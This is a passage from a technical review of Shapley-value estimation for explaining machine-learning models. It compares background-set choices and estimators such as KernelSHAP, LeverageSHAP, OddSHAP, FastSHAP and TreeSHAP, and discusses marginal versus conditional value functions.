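However, this baseline is very lenient. Its formula gives a threshold of about 0.125 for ten features. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance between explanations using 100 random rows and those using the full training data was only 0.006 to 0.010, depending on the model. The baseline for overlap is much stricter, since any change in the top three features exceeded it. The thresholds therefore explain some of the difference between the two measures, but the figures for the top feature don't depend on any threshold.

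When attributions are nearly equal, features can change rank often even though the distances between runs are small. If the top two features have attributions of 0.021 and 0.020 in one run and swap values in the next, the ℓ2 distance is only 0.0014, but the top feature has changed. A borrower who asked for the main reason behind a decision would get a different answer.

### Where the disagreement comes from

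Hwang and colleagues say they could not fully control the random choice of coalitions, so they don't attribute all the disagreement to the background. This caveat applies to German Credit, where the runs had to sample coalitions. But on Give Me Some Credit, the budget covers all 1,024 coalitions, so coalition sampling can't explain the disagreement.

The SHAP library's ten-feature limit can't have caused the disagreement on this dataset, because the model has only ten features. A change in the model's output between runs is also unlikely, because the attributions and base values from each of the five runs added up to the same prediction, to within rounding. The disagreement must therefore come almost entirely from the background rows.

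Tests with the full training data as the background support this conclusion. On Diabetes, where the run also covers every coalition, the share of comparisons above the baseline fell to 0% on all measures. On German Credit, the top three features still differed in about 9–13% of pairs for the two neural models. Every run used the same 790 rows, so the choice of rows can't explain these remaining differences.

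On Give Me Some Credit, then, each run returned the exact Shapley values for its own 100 rows, so adding coalitions would not have made the runs agree. Using 1,600 random rows instead of 100 took 16 times the computation and reduced the share of pairs whose top three features differed from 49% to 19%. On some datasets, a larger background sometimes gave more disagreement than a smaller one.

When every run covers all the coalitions, averaging five attributions computed with 100 background rows each gives the same result as one attribution computed with all 500 rows. A tester who has already done five runs can therefore use the average as the reference and estimate its error from the differences between the runs.

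On Give Me Some Credit and ACS Income, changing the background rows generally changed the explanations more than retraining the model with a different seed did, but on the two smaller datasets retraining usually mattered more. High-confidence predictions did not always have more stable explanations. The FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, yet no feature was in that applicant's top three in more than three of the five runs. This was an extreme case, since a typical applicant in the same test set had three features that each appeared in the top three in at least four runs.

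### A test with 278 features

Hwang and colleagues also tested the two neural models on Arrhythmia, a heart-disease dataset with 278 features and 420 patients. They kept the budget at 1,024 coalitions and the background at 100 rows, and used the SHAP library's ten-feature limit. The top feature differed in 34–38% of pairs, and the top three differed in 78–84%.

Here the cause is much less clear. Each run sampled only a tiny fraction of the possible coalitions, and the lasso chose which ten features to keep. On average, two runs shared only about five of their ten features. In 64–78% of the cases where the top three differed, the difference involved a feature that the other run had dropped. CTE rows gave nearly as much disagreement as random rows, perhaps because much of it came from the choice of coalitions and the lasso.

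The result is a warning about default settings for models with many features. It doesn't show how much a better background would help, or that more features make the background itself less reliable.

### Choosing a smaller background

Random sampling is the simplest way to shrink a background set, and on average it gives the right answer for the population. But a single sample of 100 rows may contain too many or too few unusual cases.

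K-means uses cluster centres instead. According to Hwang and colleagues, the SHAP library rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value that occurs in the data, and KernelSHAP weights each centre by the size of its cluster. A rounded centre can still be a combination of values that no real row has.

In the three-feature example, a single cluster has its centre at (0, 0.5, 0). Rounding turns 0.5 into 0 or 1, so the summary is the same as one of the two original rows. The attributions are then (2, 0.5, 0.5) or (2, 0, 1), whereas using both rows as the background gives (2, 0.25, 0.75).

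Replacing a cluster with its average can cause an error even without rounding. Suppose a model outputs 1 for anyone with more than three missed payments and 0 for everyone else. If nine people in a cluster have missed none and one has missed ten, the model's average output for the cluster is 0.1. The cluster's centre, which is the average of those ten people, has one missed payment, so the model outputs 0 for it.

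In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, k-means backgrounds gave very similar explanations from run to run, but these were often far from the explanations computed with the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the average ℓ2 distance was 0.026 to 0.051, roughly three to eight times as large as for random rows. With the decision tree, the top three features differed from those found with the full background in 89% of comparisons for k-means, against 6% for random rows and 16% for CTE.

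The decision-tree result is the most reliable because its totals from the sampled and full-background runs matched to within rounding, which was not the case for some of the neural models.

Geada and colleagues got a more favourable result for k-means on the Californian house prices, where 100 centres gave attributions very similar to those from all 16,512 training rows. They compared the attributions on a chart and didn't count changes in the top features, so they could have missed small differences in rank. The results may also differ because of the data. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit fell seriously behind, and cluster centres may represent such rare cases poorly.

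Hwang and colleagues point out that a k-means background defines a different estimand, so its values can differ from the full-background values without being wrong. The difference is an error if the tester says that the reference represents the training data. Averaging repeated runs won't remove that error, because every run gives nearly the same wrong values.

Distribution compression tries to keep the low cost of a small sample while representing the data more accurately. Baniecki and colleagues use kernel thinning, which selects real rows so that the averages of many smooth functions over the selection are close to their averages over the full data. The largest mismatch, over a standard family of such functions, is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They prove that, for every coalition,

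|v(S) with all rows − v(S) with selected rows| ≤ C · MMD

where C is a bound on the size of the model's output. The MMD in this bound is calculated from smoothed versions of the two sets of rows. The selection needs no model outputs, so a tester can use the same rows for any model trained on the data. Reducing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second.

Baniecki and colleagues compared CTE with random samples of the same size, repeating each test 33 times. With KernelSHAP, CTE reduced the average error by 38–40% on four datasets, including Give Me Some Credit. Random sampling would need about 2.7 times as many rows for a 39% reduction, since (1/0.61)² is 2.7. This agrees with their broader finding that CTE often matches random sampling with a half to a third as many model evaluations.

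Their reference was the explanation with the full validation set as the background. For large datasets, they instead used a sample 20 times the size of the compressed set, which is large enough to have little effect on the comparison. They also tested clustering and found that it didn't consistently represent the data better than random rows.

CTE's improvement on Give Me Some Credit looks smaller in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues. Across their five models, the average distance from the full-background explanation was 0.006 to 0.009 with CTE and 0.006 to 0.010 with random rows. The two studies used different models and error measures, so they don't contradict each other. CTE takes little extra computation, so a tester has little reason to avoid it, but they still need to check how much the explanation depends on the background rows.

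### What a reference run should report

A tester who uses KernelSHAP as a reference should report the following about its background set:

- **The population.** "Training data" is a different comparison from "approved applicants" or "the cheapest houses", and a reader needs to know which one the attributions refer to.
- **The number of rows and how the tester chose them.** This includes the random seed and, for k-means, the number of centres, their weights and any rounding. Baniecki and colleagues note that people can manipulate explanations by biasing the sample, or by trying seeds until they get a result they like.
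- **The base value, v(∅).** If two runs on the same model have clearly different base values, their backgrounds differ. Matching base values don't prove that the backgrounds are the same.
- **The background of the method under test.** If it differs from the reference's, the score includes the difference between the two games as well as any error in the method.
- **The variation between backgrounds.** The tester should measure this with the same score as the main comparison, because a small ℓ2 distance says little about the top feature.

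The last item shows how high a method can score. In the Give Me Some Credit experiment, Hwang and colleagues identified the top feature for each borrower by averaging the absolute attributions from the five random-row runs. That feature came first in only 70.2% of the runs. A method that always identified it would therefore agree with a single run about the top feature only about 70% of the time, and a tester who didn't know this could blame the method for the other 30%.

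## Faster ways to estimate the same values

Compressing the background set makes each coalition faster to evaluate. Newer estimators reduce the number of coalitions each run needs by choosing them better, fitting a richer model to the results, or training a network that needs no coalitions after training. For tree models, one method computes the exact values directly.

In addition to being fast, a better reference method should be consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the exact Shapley values as computation increases. It should also use the same value function as the methods being scored.

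### Sampling by leverage score

Musco and Witter keep KernelSHAP's regression but change how it draws coalitions. An equation's leverage score measures how much the regression's fit depends on that equation, and is high when few other equations carry similar information. Musco and Witter prove that the leverage score of a coalition S is 1/C(d,|S|), one divided by the number of coalitions of that size. In the three-feature example, each of the six coalitions has a leverage score of 1/3.

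Every coalition size therefore has the same total leverage score. To sample by leverage, the new method, LeverageSHAP, picks a size s from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability, then picks a random coalition of that size. It corrects for the changed probabilities by giving each coalition a regression weight proportional to 1/(s·(d − s)). With 100 features, KernelSHAP's basic scheme draws coalitions of size 1 or 99 about 20% of the time, compared with 2% for LeverageSHAP.

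Musco and Witter's theorem says that for an expected budget of order

d·log(d/δ) + d/(ε·δ)

the regression error of the estimate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than 1 + ε times the smallest possible error. This regression error is the weighted squared error over all the coalitions, including those that the run never evaluated. The exact Shapley values have the smallest possible error, so the theorem guarantees a fit almost as good as theirs.

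A good fit doesn't directly mean accurate attributions, so Musco and Witter derive a second bound:

squared ℓ2 distance from the exact values ≤ ε · γ · (sum of the squared Shapley values)

Here γ compares the part of the game the best additive model misses with the part it captures. In the three-feature example, γ is 0.077, so with ε = 0.1 the estimate is within 0.19 of the exact values (2, 0.25, 0.75). Feature 2's estimated attribution could still be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.40, because the bound applies to the total error, not to each feature's error separately. On four datasets with 4 to 12 features, the median γ was between 0.14 and 0.40.

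For a fixed ε, the budget grows only slightly faster than d. The previous estimate, that KernelSHAP's budget must grow slightly faster than d², was for a stricter target, which was to keep the error to 10% of each attribution when d features share a fixed total equally. To meet that target with LeverageSHAP, ε must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d, so the budget again grows slightly faster than d². The theorem gives only an order of growth, so a tester can't use it to calculate the number of coalitions needed.

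Whether leverage sampling helps depends on the coalition sizes at which the additive model fits v badly. If the model's typical error is the same at every size, independent draws under KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP give the same variance. With 100 features, KernelSHAP's variance would be 2.6 times LeverageSHAP's if all the error were at size 50, but LeverageSHAP's would be almost ten times KernelSHAP's if all the error were at sizes 1 and 99.

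Musco and Witter tested leverage sampling on eight datasets with budgets from 5d to 160d. Averaged over the runs that could not evaluate every coalition, LeverageSHAP's mean squared error was half that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. This average includes some very large reductions on small problems, such as 95% on Californian house prices, which has eight features. On the four largest datasets, which have 60 to 101 features, the reduction averaged 35%. Under the 1/m rule, KernelSHAP would need a budget about 1.5 times as large to reduce its error by 35%.

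Some of that gain could come from other differences between the two programs. A closer comparison uses versions that both draw coalitions in complementary pairs with replacement and differ only in their sampling probabilities. With these versions, leverage sampling lowered the error by 38–47% on the same four datasets at a budget of 10d.

Musco and Witter also added random noise to v and found that LeverageSHAP kept its lead at low and moderate noise levels. They say this result is relevant to value functions estimated from a finite background. But they drew the noise separately for each coalition, whereas with a small background set the same rows are used for every coalition, so sampling more coalitions won't average out the error from those rows.

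LeverageSHAP is the easiest replacement for KernelSHAP as a reference because it solves the same regression and converges to the same values. Its theoretical guarantee is a weaker reason to choose it than it may seem. The released program fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, and Musco and Witter say their proof doesn't strictly cover this version. They also report that Tyler Chen and colleagues (2025) later established finite-budget guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.

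### Adding interactions to the regression

KernelSHAP fits an additive model to a game that usually contains interactions. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds terms for groups of features. Each added term contributes a fixed amount when all the features in its group are present. After fitting, PolySHAP divides each group's amount equally among its features.

In the three-feature example, a model with terms for pairs fits v exactly. Its terms are the elementary games from the uniqueness proof, so dividing each one equally among its features gives the exact Shapley values. Even when the model doesn't fit exactly, PolySHAP gives the exact values once it has evaluated every coalition, whichever groups of features the user included. With fewer coalitions, a closer fit is meant to reduce sampling error by leaving less variation unexplained.

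The number of terms grows quickly with the number of features. Including every group of up to three features takes 469 terms for 14 features, 4,525 for 30 and 171,801 for 101. The run needs at least about as many coalitions as terms, and the arithmetic for setting up the regression grows with the square of the number of terms. With 30 features, a third-order fit takes roughly 23,000 times as much arithmetic as KernelSHAP's additive fit to the same coalitions. The regression can take up most of the running time for a fast tree model, though for a large neural network the model calls may still take longer.

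Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 games with 8 to 101 features, explaining 30 predictions in each and using up to 20,000 coalitions. The table gives the mean squared error for some of these games. Every method drew coalitions in complementary pairs, and the KernelSHAP version used leverage sampling, so it was already better than the 2017 method.

| Game | Model | Features | KernelSHAP | Third-order PolySHAP | Error ratio |
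|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | random forest | 8 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 138 |
| Adult census | random forest | 14 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 63 |
| Real estate | random forest | 15 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,926 |
| Image, 9 patches | vision transformer | 9 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 |
| Film review | DistilBERT (language model) | 14 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 |

The gains were very large for the random forests and small for the two neural networks. With 60 or more features, PolySHAP could include only a few of the three-feature groups, and its advantage was modest. In tests without pairing on these larger games, it ranked the features less accurately than the simpler estimators, although it did well at finding the top five. Fumagalli and colleagues suspect that features with small attributions caused the less accurate ranking. This matters for a reference standard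 because Spearman correlation weights the order of unimportant features as much as the order of important ones.

For a model with up to about 15 features, PolySHAP is a sound reference, but a tester with enough compute to run it can often evaluate every coalition instead.

### Why pairing works

Covert and Lee had only experimental evidence for pairing in the original KernelSHAP. For KernelSHAP users, the most useful result in PolySHAP is Fumagalli and colleagues' proof that, with paired coalitions, the additive fit gives exactly the same attributions as a fit with terms for all pairs of features, provided the run has enough coalitions to determine the larger fit. This holds for every game, including those with interactions among more than two features. Paired KernelSHAP therefore gives the second-order answer while solving only the smaller regression.

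Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a more general explanation. They split the game into two parts. If S′ is the complement of S, then

- the odd part is [v(S) − v(S′)]/2, which changes sign when S and S′ swap places
- the even part is [v(S) + v(S′)]/2, which stays the same.

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In a game with only an even part, every group has the same value as its complement. If adding feature i to a group T raises the value by 0.3, then adding i to the complement of T ∪ {i} produces the complement of T and lowers the value by 0.3. The Shapley formula gives both steps the same weight, so they cancel. Every step is cancelled in this way, so every attribution is zero.

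In the three-feature example, coalition {3} has the value 0.5 and its complement {1, 2} has the value 2. The odd part for {3} is −0.75 and the even part is 1.25. Adding the odd part to half the total of 3 gives feature 3's Shapley value, 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.25 for feature 2 and 2 for feature 1. KernelSHAP's additive model is off by 0.25 on four of the six coalition values, but these errors are all in the even part, so they don't affect the attributions.

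When a run draws coalitions in pairs, the regression separates into one fit to the odd part and another to the even part. Without pairing, the even part adds noise to the estimates. By the same argument, raising the maximum interaction size in a paired fit from an odd number of features to the next even number, such as from three to four, doesn't change the attributions. Fumagalli and colleagues had observed this pattern in the PolySHAP experiments but had proved only the first case.

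### Fitting only the odd part

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* introduces OddSHAP, which uses this result to avoid unnecessary terms. OddSHAP replaces PolySHAP's terms with Fourier terms. Each Fourier term is defined by a group of features and equals +1 if a coalition contains an even number of them and −1 if it contains an odd number. For a group of two, a coalition and its complement always get the same sign, so the term is purely even and OddSHAP can drop it. For a group of three, they get opposite signs, so the term is purely odd.

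There are still too many groups of three or five features to include them all, so OddSHAP first fits decision trees to the sampled coalition values and uses the trees to find the odd terms that seem to matter most. It then runs the regression with about one term for every ten coalitions. If the budget is below 10d, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the fitted trees.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with ten other estimators on eight games. The table gives the average mean squared error for three of them at budgets of roughly 100 coalitions per feature. RegressionMSR, which *OperatorSHAP* uses for its larger references, also fits trees to the coalition values. It computes those trees' exact Shapley values and adds a correction estimated from the trees' errors.

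| Game | Features | Coalitions | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review (DistilBERT) | 14 | 1,440 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Real estate | 15 | 1,722 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Image (vision transformer) | 16 | 1,705 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
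| Synthetic, independent | 60 | 5,521 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Synthetic, correlated | 60 | 5,521 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| NHANES health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Communities and crime | 101 | 11,126 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP's error was 4 to 16 times smaller than LeverageSHAP's on the five games with 30 or more features, all of which explain tree models. On the two neural networks, its error was 1.7 and 2.7 times smaller, and RegressionMSR did slightly better than OddSHAP. But RegressionMSR did worse than LeverageSHAP on two of the tree games, so it isn't a safe default.

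A method that is accurate on trees can be much less accurate on other models. FFD-RD, another method in the comparison, evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. It had the smallest error of any method on the breast-cancer trees, 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, but its error was about 20 times LeverageSHAP's on the film reviews and about 15 times on the images. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions among many features were negligible in the tree models but not in the neural networks.

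OddSHAP is consistent, so it could serve as a reference, but its regression requires much more computation as the number of coalitions grows, because the number of terms grows too. With 10,000 coalitions, the regression has about 1,000 terms and takes around 5 billion arithmetic steps. With 100,000 coalitions, it takes 5 trillion, while LeverageSHAP would need about 1 billion for 101 features. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of terms when there are many coalitions. They also found that too many terms made the estimates worse, because the regression began to fit noise.

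### Choosing coalitions as the run proceeds

All the estimators so far fix how they sample before evaluating v, and treat all features alike. An adaptive method instead uses the values already computed to choose which coalition to evaluate next. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every coalition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The model treats two coalitions as similar if they differ in few features, and it learns from the data how much each feature matters for similarity. ShapleyOG then evaluates the pair of complementary coalitions expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

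An earlier method, ShaplEIG, also worked this way, but could take hours or days because it refitted its model after every evaluation. The time each refit takes grows with the cube of the number of observations. ShapleyOG models only the odd part of the game, so each pair of coalitions becomes one observation. This halves the number of observations and cuts that time to an eighth. Rundel and colleagues prove that this changes neither the estimated Shapley values nor their uncertainty, for given model settings. ShapleyOG also refits less often and uses a faster formula for the uncertainty. Together, these changes made the computation outside the model calls up to 1,634 times faster, with accuracy similar to ShaplEIG's.

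Rundel and colleagues report that ShapleyOG had a lower average error than LeverageSHAP, RegressionMSR and OddSHAP for the same total computing time when each evaluation of v took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. Many KernelSHAP problems meet the first condition. If a model takes a millisecond per row, evaluating one coalition with 100 background rows takes a tenth of a second, unless the model can process the rows in parallel. With a single background row, it takes a millisecond, and the time spent choosing coalitions might be better spent evaluating more of them.

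ShapleyOG is useful as a reference because it estimates its own uncertainty. But that estimate is accurate only if the Gaussian process models the game well, so a tester should still check it against repeated runs. ShapleyOG also uses a different set of coalitions for each prediction, so it can't reuse matrix calculations across predictions as KernelSHAP can.

### Training a network to explain

FastSHAP, the method of Jethani and colleagues, takes most of the computation out of the individual explanation. It trains a second network that receives an input x and returns d attributions, φ1(x), …, φd(x). Training repeats four steps:

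1. Draw an input x from the training data.
2. Draw a coalition S with the same probabilities as KernelSHAP, and evaluate v(S) for that input.
3. Add the same amount to every attribution so that they sum to the prediction minus v(∅).
4. Adjust the network to reduce [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φi(x)]², where the sum runs over the features in S.

Step 4 uses the same squared error that KernelSHAP minimises, so training doesn't require precomputed Shapley values. KernelSHAP solves a new regression for each input, while FastSHAP trains one network to solve all of them. If the network were flexible enough and training found the best solution, its outputs would be the exact Shapley values. Once trained, the network produces each explanation in a single pass.

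The saving depends on how many predictions need explaining. Suppose training makes 100 passes over 10,000 inputs and evaluates 32 coalitions for each input on every pass. That is 32 million evaluations of v. In the tests by Jethani and colleagues, KernelSHAP typically needed about 1,600 evaluations per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy. The break-even point is

32,000,000 / 1,600 = 20,000 explanations

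At a millisecond per evaluation, KernelSHAP and FastSHAP each take about nine hours to explain 20,000 predictions. For a million predictions, KernelSHAP would take about 18 days, while FastSHAP would still take about nine hours, plus a very short time to run its network. For 200 predictions, KernelSHAP would finish in just over five minutes. These figures leave out the time needed to update the network and train any surrogate for v, which would raise the break-even point. It would also be higher against a better estimator than KernelSHAP. If LeverageSHAP needed half as many evaluations, FastSHAP would break even at 40,000 explanations. FastSHAP also has to be retrained if the model or the background set changes.

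FastSHAP is a poor reference even when it takes little compute. A tester who doubts a KernelSHAP value can run more coalitions for that prediction, but rerunning FastSHAP's trained network gives the same answer. The network may also be less accurate for inputs unlike its training data, and checking the sum of the attributions won't reveal these errors because step 3 makes the sum correct in every case.

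*OperatorSHAP*, by Stiller and colleagues, is a current example of a learned explainer. In its test on Burgers' equation, a short KernelSHAP run failed on the largest grid. Long runs are impractical for a user who needs thousands of explanations on such a grid, so a learned explainer is useful for routine work. But checking its accuracy still requires a slower estimator, and Stiller and colleagues usually needed long RegressionMSR runs to do this on the larger grids.

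### Exact values for trees

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed for decision trees and sums of trees, computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time by using the tree's structure. Its two main versions use different value functions.

The interventional version uses the marginal value function, like KernelSHAP. It takes one background row and one leaf at a time. Some features on the path to the leaf pass their tests only with the explained input's value, so they must be present for the model to reach the leaf. Others pass only with the background value, so they must be absent. If there are a features of the first kind and b of the second, the Shapley values for that leaf have a simple formula. Each feature that must be present gets the leaf's output times

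(a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)!

and each feature that must be absent gets minus the output times a!·(b − 1)!/(a + b)!. TreeSHAP adds these amounts over all the leaves and trees and averages them over the background rows, without listing any coalitions.

For inputs of 0 and 1, the product x2·x3 in the three-feature example works as a small tree with one leaf that outputs 1 and requires both features to be 1. For the background row (0,0,0), both features must be present to reach that leaf, so a = 2, b = 0 and each feature gets 1/2. For the row (0,1,0), feature 2 equals 1 whether or not it is present, so only feature 3 must be present. Feature 3 therefore gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. The averages are 0.25 for feature 2 and 0.75 for feature 3, as before.

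The path-dependent version needs no background set. When a test involves an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that took each one. This can give different values from the marginal value function. Suppose a tree for x2·x3 tests feature 2 first, and half the training rows are (0,0) while the other half are (1,1). For the input (1,1), the marginal value function gives each feature 0.25. The path-dependent version gives feature 2 the whole 0.5 and feature 3 nothing, because every training row that passed the first test also passed the second. If the tree tested feature 3 first, feature 3 would get the whole 0.5.

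For a tree model, the interventional version with the same background rows should therefore replace KernelSHAP as the reference. It gives the values KernelSHAP would converge to, with no sampling error. With a boosted classifier, the tester must check that both methods explain the same output, because the formula above applies to the summed score, not the probability computed from it.

### Where the true values come from

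To measure an estimator's error, researchers need the right answer, and each way of getting one limits what the test can show.

| Method tested | Source of the true values | Models |
|---|---|---|
| LeverageSHAP | TreeSHAP | boosted trees, 4 to 101 features |
| PolySHAP | path-dependent TreeSHAP; every coalition | random forests, 8 to 101 features; neural networks, 9 to 16 |
| OddSHAP | interventional TreeSHAP with 50 background rows; every coalition | boosted trees, 15 to 101 features; neural networks, 14 and 16 |
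| FastSHAP | KernelSHAP run to convergence | tabular models, 12 to 96 features |
| OperatorSHAP | exact values; usually long RegressionMSR runs | up to 16 grid points; larger grids |

Trees are often used for testing because they are the only models here with exact values for dozens of features, but they may favour some methods. Musco and Witter used trees with at most four tests on any path, so no interaction in their games involves more than four features. By the odd-part argument, a third-order fit with paired coalitions would recover the exact Shapley values of such a model once it had enough equations. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge in the PolySHAP paper that RegressionMSR has an inherent advantage on their tabular games because it approximates tree models with other trees.

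The tests of LeverageSHAP, PolySHAP and OddSHAP don't include exact values for any neural network with more than 16 features. Testers most need an estimated reference for these larger networks, and the evidence there comes from long runs of one estimator or another. OddSHAP beat LeverageSHAP on both small networks and large trees, but the large gains on trees may not carry over to a network with 200 inputs.

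### Choosing the reference

With up to about 15 features, a tester can usually evaluate every coalition, which takes at most 32,768 values of v per prediction. For a sum of trees, interventional TreeSHAP is exact at any size. In either case, sampling with KernelSHAP adds error for no benefit, unless the purpose is to test KernelSHAP itself.

For neural networks and other black-box models with more features, KernelSHAP is now a baseline that new estimators should outperform. Outperforming only KernelSHAP, particularly a version without pairing, doesn't show that a new estimator improves on LeverageSHAP or OddSHAP. These newer methods also give better reference values for the same budget. LeverageSHAP requires the smallest change, and OddSHAP is probably more accurate when the budget is at least several tens of coalitions per feature.

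KernelSHAP remains the practical reference for comparing results with earlier papers, or when the tester needs widely used software and has time for a long run that keeps every feature. Its error at a given budget is larger than that of the faster methods, but using about twice as many coalitions makes up a factor of two in squared error. With thousands of features, the budget may be barely enough to determine an additive fit, let alone interaction terms, and grouping the features will help more than changing the estimator.

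A tester can also run two consistent methods, such as KernelSHAP and OddSHAP, on the same value function. Because they process the coalitions differently, they are likely to disagree if there is a mistake in the feature limit, the penalty or the choice of interaction terms. Repeating KernelSHAP wouldn't reveal such a mistake, because every run would share it. Even if the two methods agree, the value function may not represent the model.

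## What it means for a feature to be absent

A KernelSHAP run can match the exact Shapley values and still misrepresent the model if it substitutes unsuitable values for absent features. When the features are related to one another, the usual ways of choosing these values can give very different attributions.

### Three value functions

Let x be the input being explained and X a random row of the data. Write x_S for the values of the features in coalition S, and x_R for the values of the rest. E[…] means an average over the data. The three main value functions are:

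- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The absent values come from a random row, whatever the present values are.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The absent values come only from rows that match x on every present feature.
- **Single-baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, b_R). The absent values come from one fixed reference row, b.

KernelSHAP normally uses marginal filling, which takes the values of all absent features from the same row. This preserves the dependence among the absent features but breaks the dependence between absent and present features. A variant called joint-marginal draws each absent feature separately, which also breaks the dependence among the absent features.

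The marginal and conditional value functions are the same if the features are independent. Even if they aren't, both functions equal the prediction when every feature is present and the average prediction when none is. Their attributions therefore have the same total, so checking that total (the efficiency property) can't show which function a program used.

A single baseline is the same as a background set with one row. In their 2022 survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues warn that a row of zeros can give counterintuitive attributions because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Suppose a linear model's prediction is 5 higher for men than for women. If the data code men as 1 and women as 0, the zero baseline gives a man's sex an attribution of 5. If the codes are reversed, the attribution is 0, although the predictions are identical. A row of averages gives the same attribution under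 both codings.

For a linear model, using a row of averages as the baseline gives the same attributions as the marginal value function. This isn't true in general. Suppose the model is x1², and x1 is −1 in half the rows and 1 in the other half. For the input x1 = 1, the marginal attribution is 0, because the model outputs 1 for every row. The average of x1 is 0, and the model outputs 0 there, so the baseline attribution is 1.

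### A feature with an exact copy

Suppose the model is f = x1 and the data include a second feature, x2, that always equals x1. The points (−1,−1) and (1,1) occur equally often, so both features have a mean of 0. The table shows the attributions that each value function produces for the prediction at (1,1), which is 1.

| Present features | Inputs used, marginal | v(S), marginal | Inputs used, conditional | v(S), conditional |
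|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−1,−1), (1,1) | 0 | (−1,−1), (1,1) | 0 |
| 1 | (1,−1), (1,1) | 1 | (1,1) | 1 |
| 2 | (−1,1), (1,1) | 0 | (1,1) | 1 |
| 1, 2 | (1,1) | 1 | (1,1) | 1 |

With marginal filling, feature 1 adds 1 whether it joins first or last, and feature 2 never adds anything, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). With conditional filling, whichever feature joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). A single baseline at the means, (0, 0), also gives (1, 0).

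Both answers are exact Shapley values, and each satisfies all four Shapley conditions for its own game. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss nearly the same example and explain that the null-player condition applies to the game v, not to the model f. Although the model never uses x2, feature 2 is not a null player in the conditional game, because learning its value reveals x1 and so changes the expected output.

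The two answers differ even when the copy is inexact. If x1 and x2 are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, conditional filling gives attributions of (1 − ρ/2, ρ/2) at the same input. A correlation of 0.2 is enough to give the unused feature a tenth of the credit.

Suppose a tester uses (1, 0) as the reference and scores a method that returns (0.5, 0.5). The ℓ2 distance is 0.71 and R² is 0, so the method would look like a poor estimator even though it computed its own target without error.

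### What the 2017 paper defines and what KernelSHAP computes

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function, but KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent and uses the marginal one instead. They add that if the model is also linear, one can replace the absent features with their averages, which means using a single baseline.

When one feature is an exact copy of another, the independence assumption fails completely. A standard KernelSHAP run that evaluates every coalition and uses all the data as background returns (1, 0), whereas the 2017 definition gives (0.5, 0.5). When features are dependent, standard KernelSHAP generally doesn't converge to the values given by that definition.

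Aas and colleagues treat the conditional values as the true ones and the standard KernelSHAP output as a poor approximation to them. Janzing and colleagues think the same output is correct because the marginal values are the right target, and that the 2017 paper gives the wrong reason for computing them. They wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

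### The case for marginal filling

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Someone who observes that x1 is high also learns something about every feature correlated with x1, while setting x1 to a high value leaves the other features as they were and reveals nothing about them. They argue that x1 must be set to find its effect on the output, because when x1 is only observed, a change in the output could come from the correlated features instead.

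Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal filling, in which the absent inputs vary as they do in the data, regardless of the values of the present ones. This may seem artificial, because a person's income affects their savings, yet marginal filling sets income without adjusting savings to match. They reply that a person's real attributes are distinct from the numbers entered into the model, and changing the number for income does not change the number for savings. The only causal fact the calculation needs is that the inputs cause the output.

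An attribution computed this way gives zero to any feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also criticise methods that give credit to features the model doesn't reference. In the copied-feature example, conditional filling gives credit to the feature the model ignores, while marginal filling gives it zero.

### The case for conditional filling

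Aas and colleagues hold that v(S) should represent the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in S. The conditional average predicts that output with the smallest expected squared error. In the copied-feature example, someone who knows that x2 is 1 can be certain that the output is 1. Marginal filling gives 0 because it ignores the dependence between x1 and x2.

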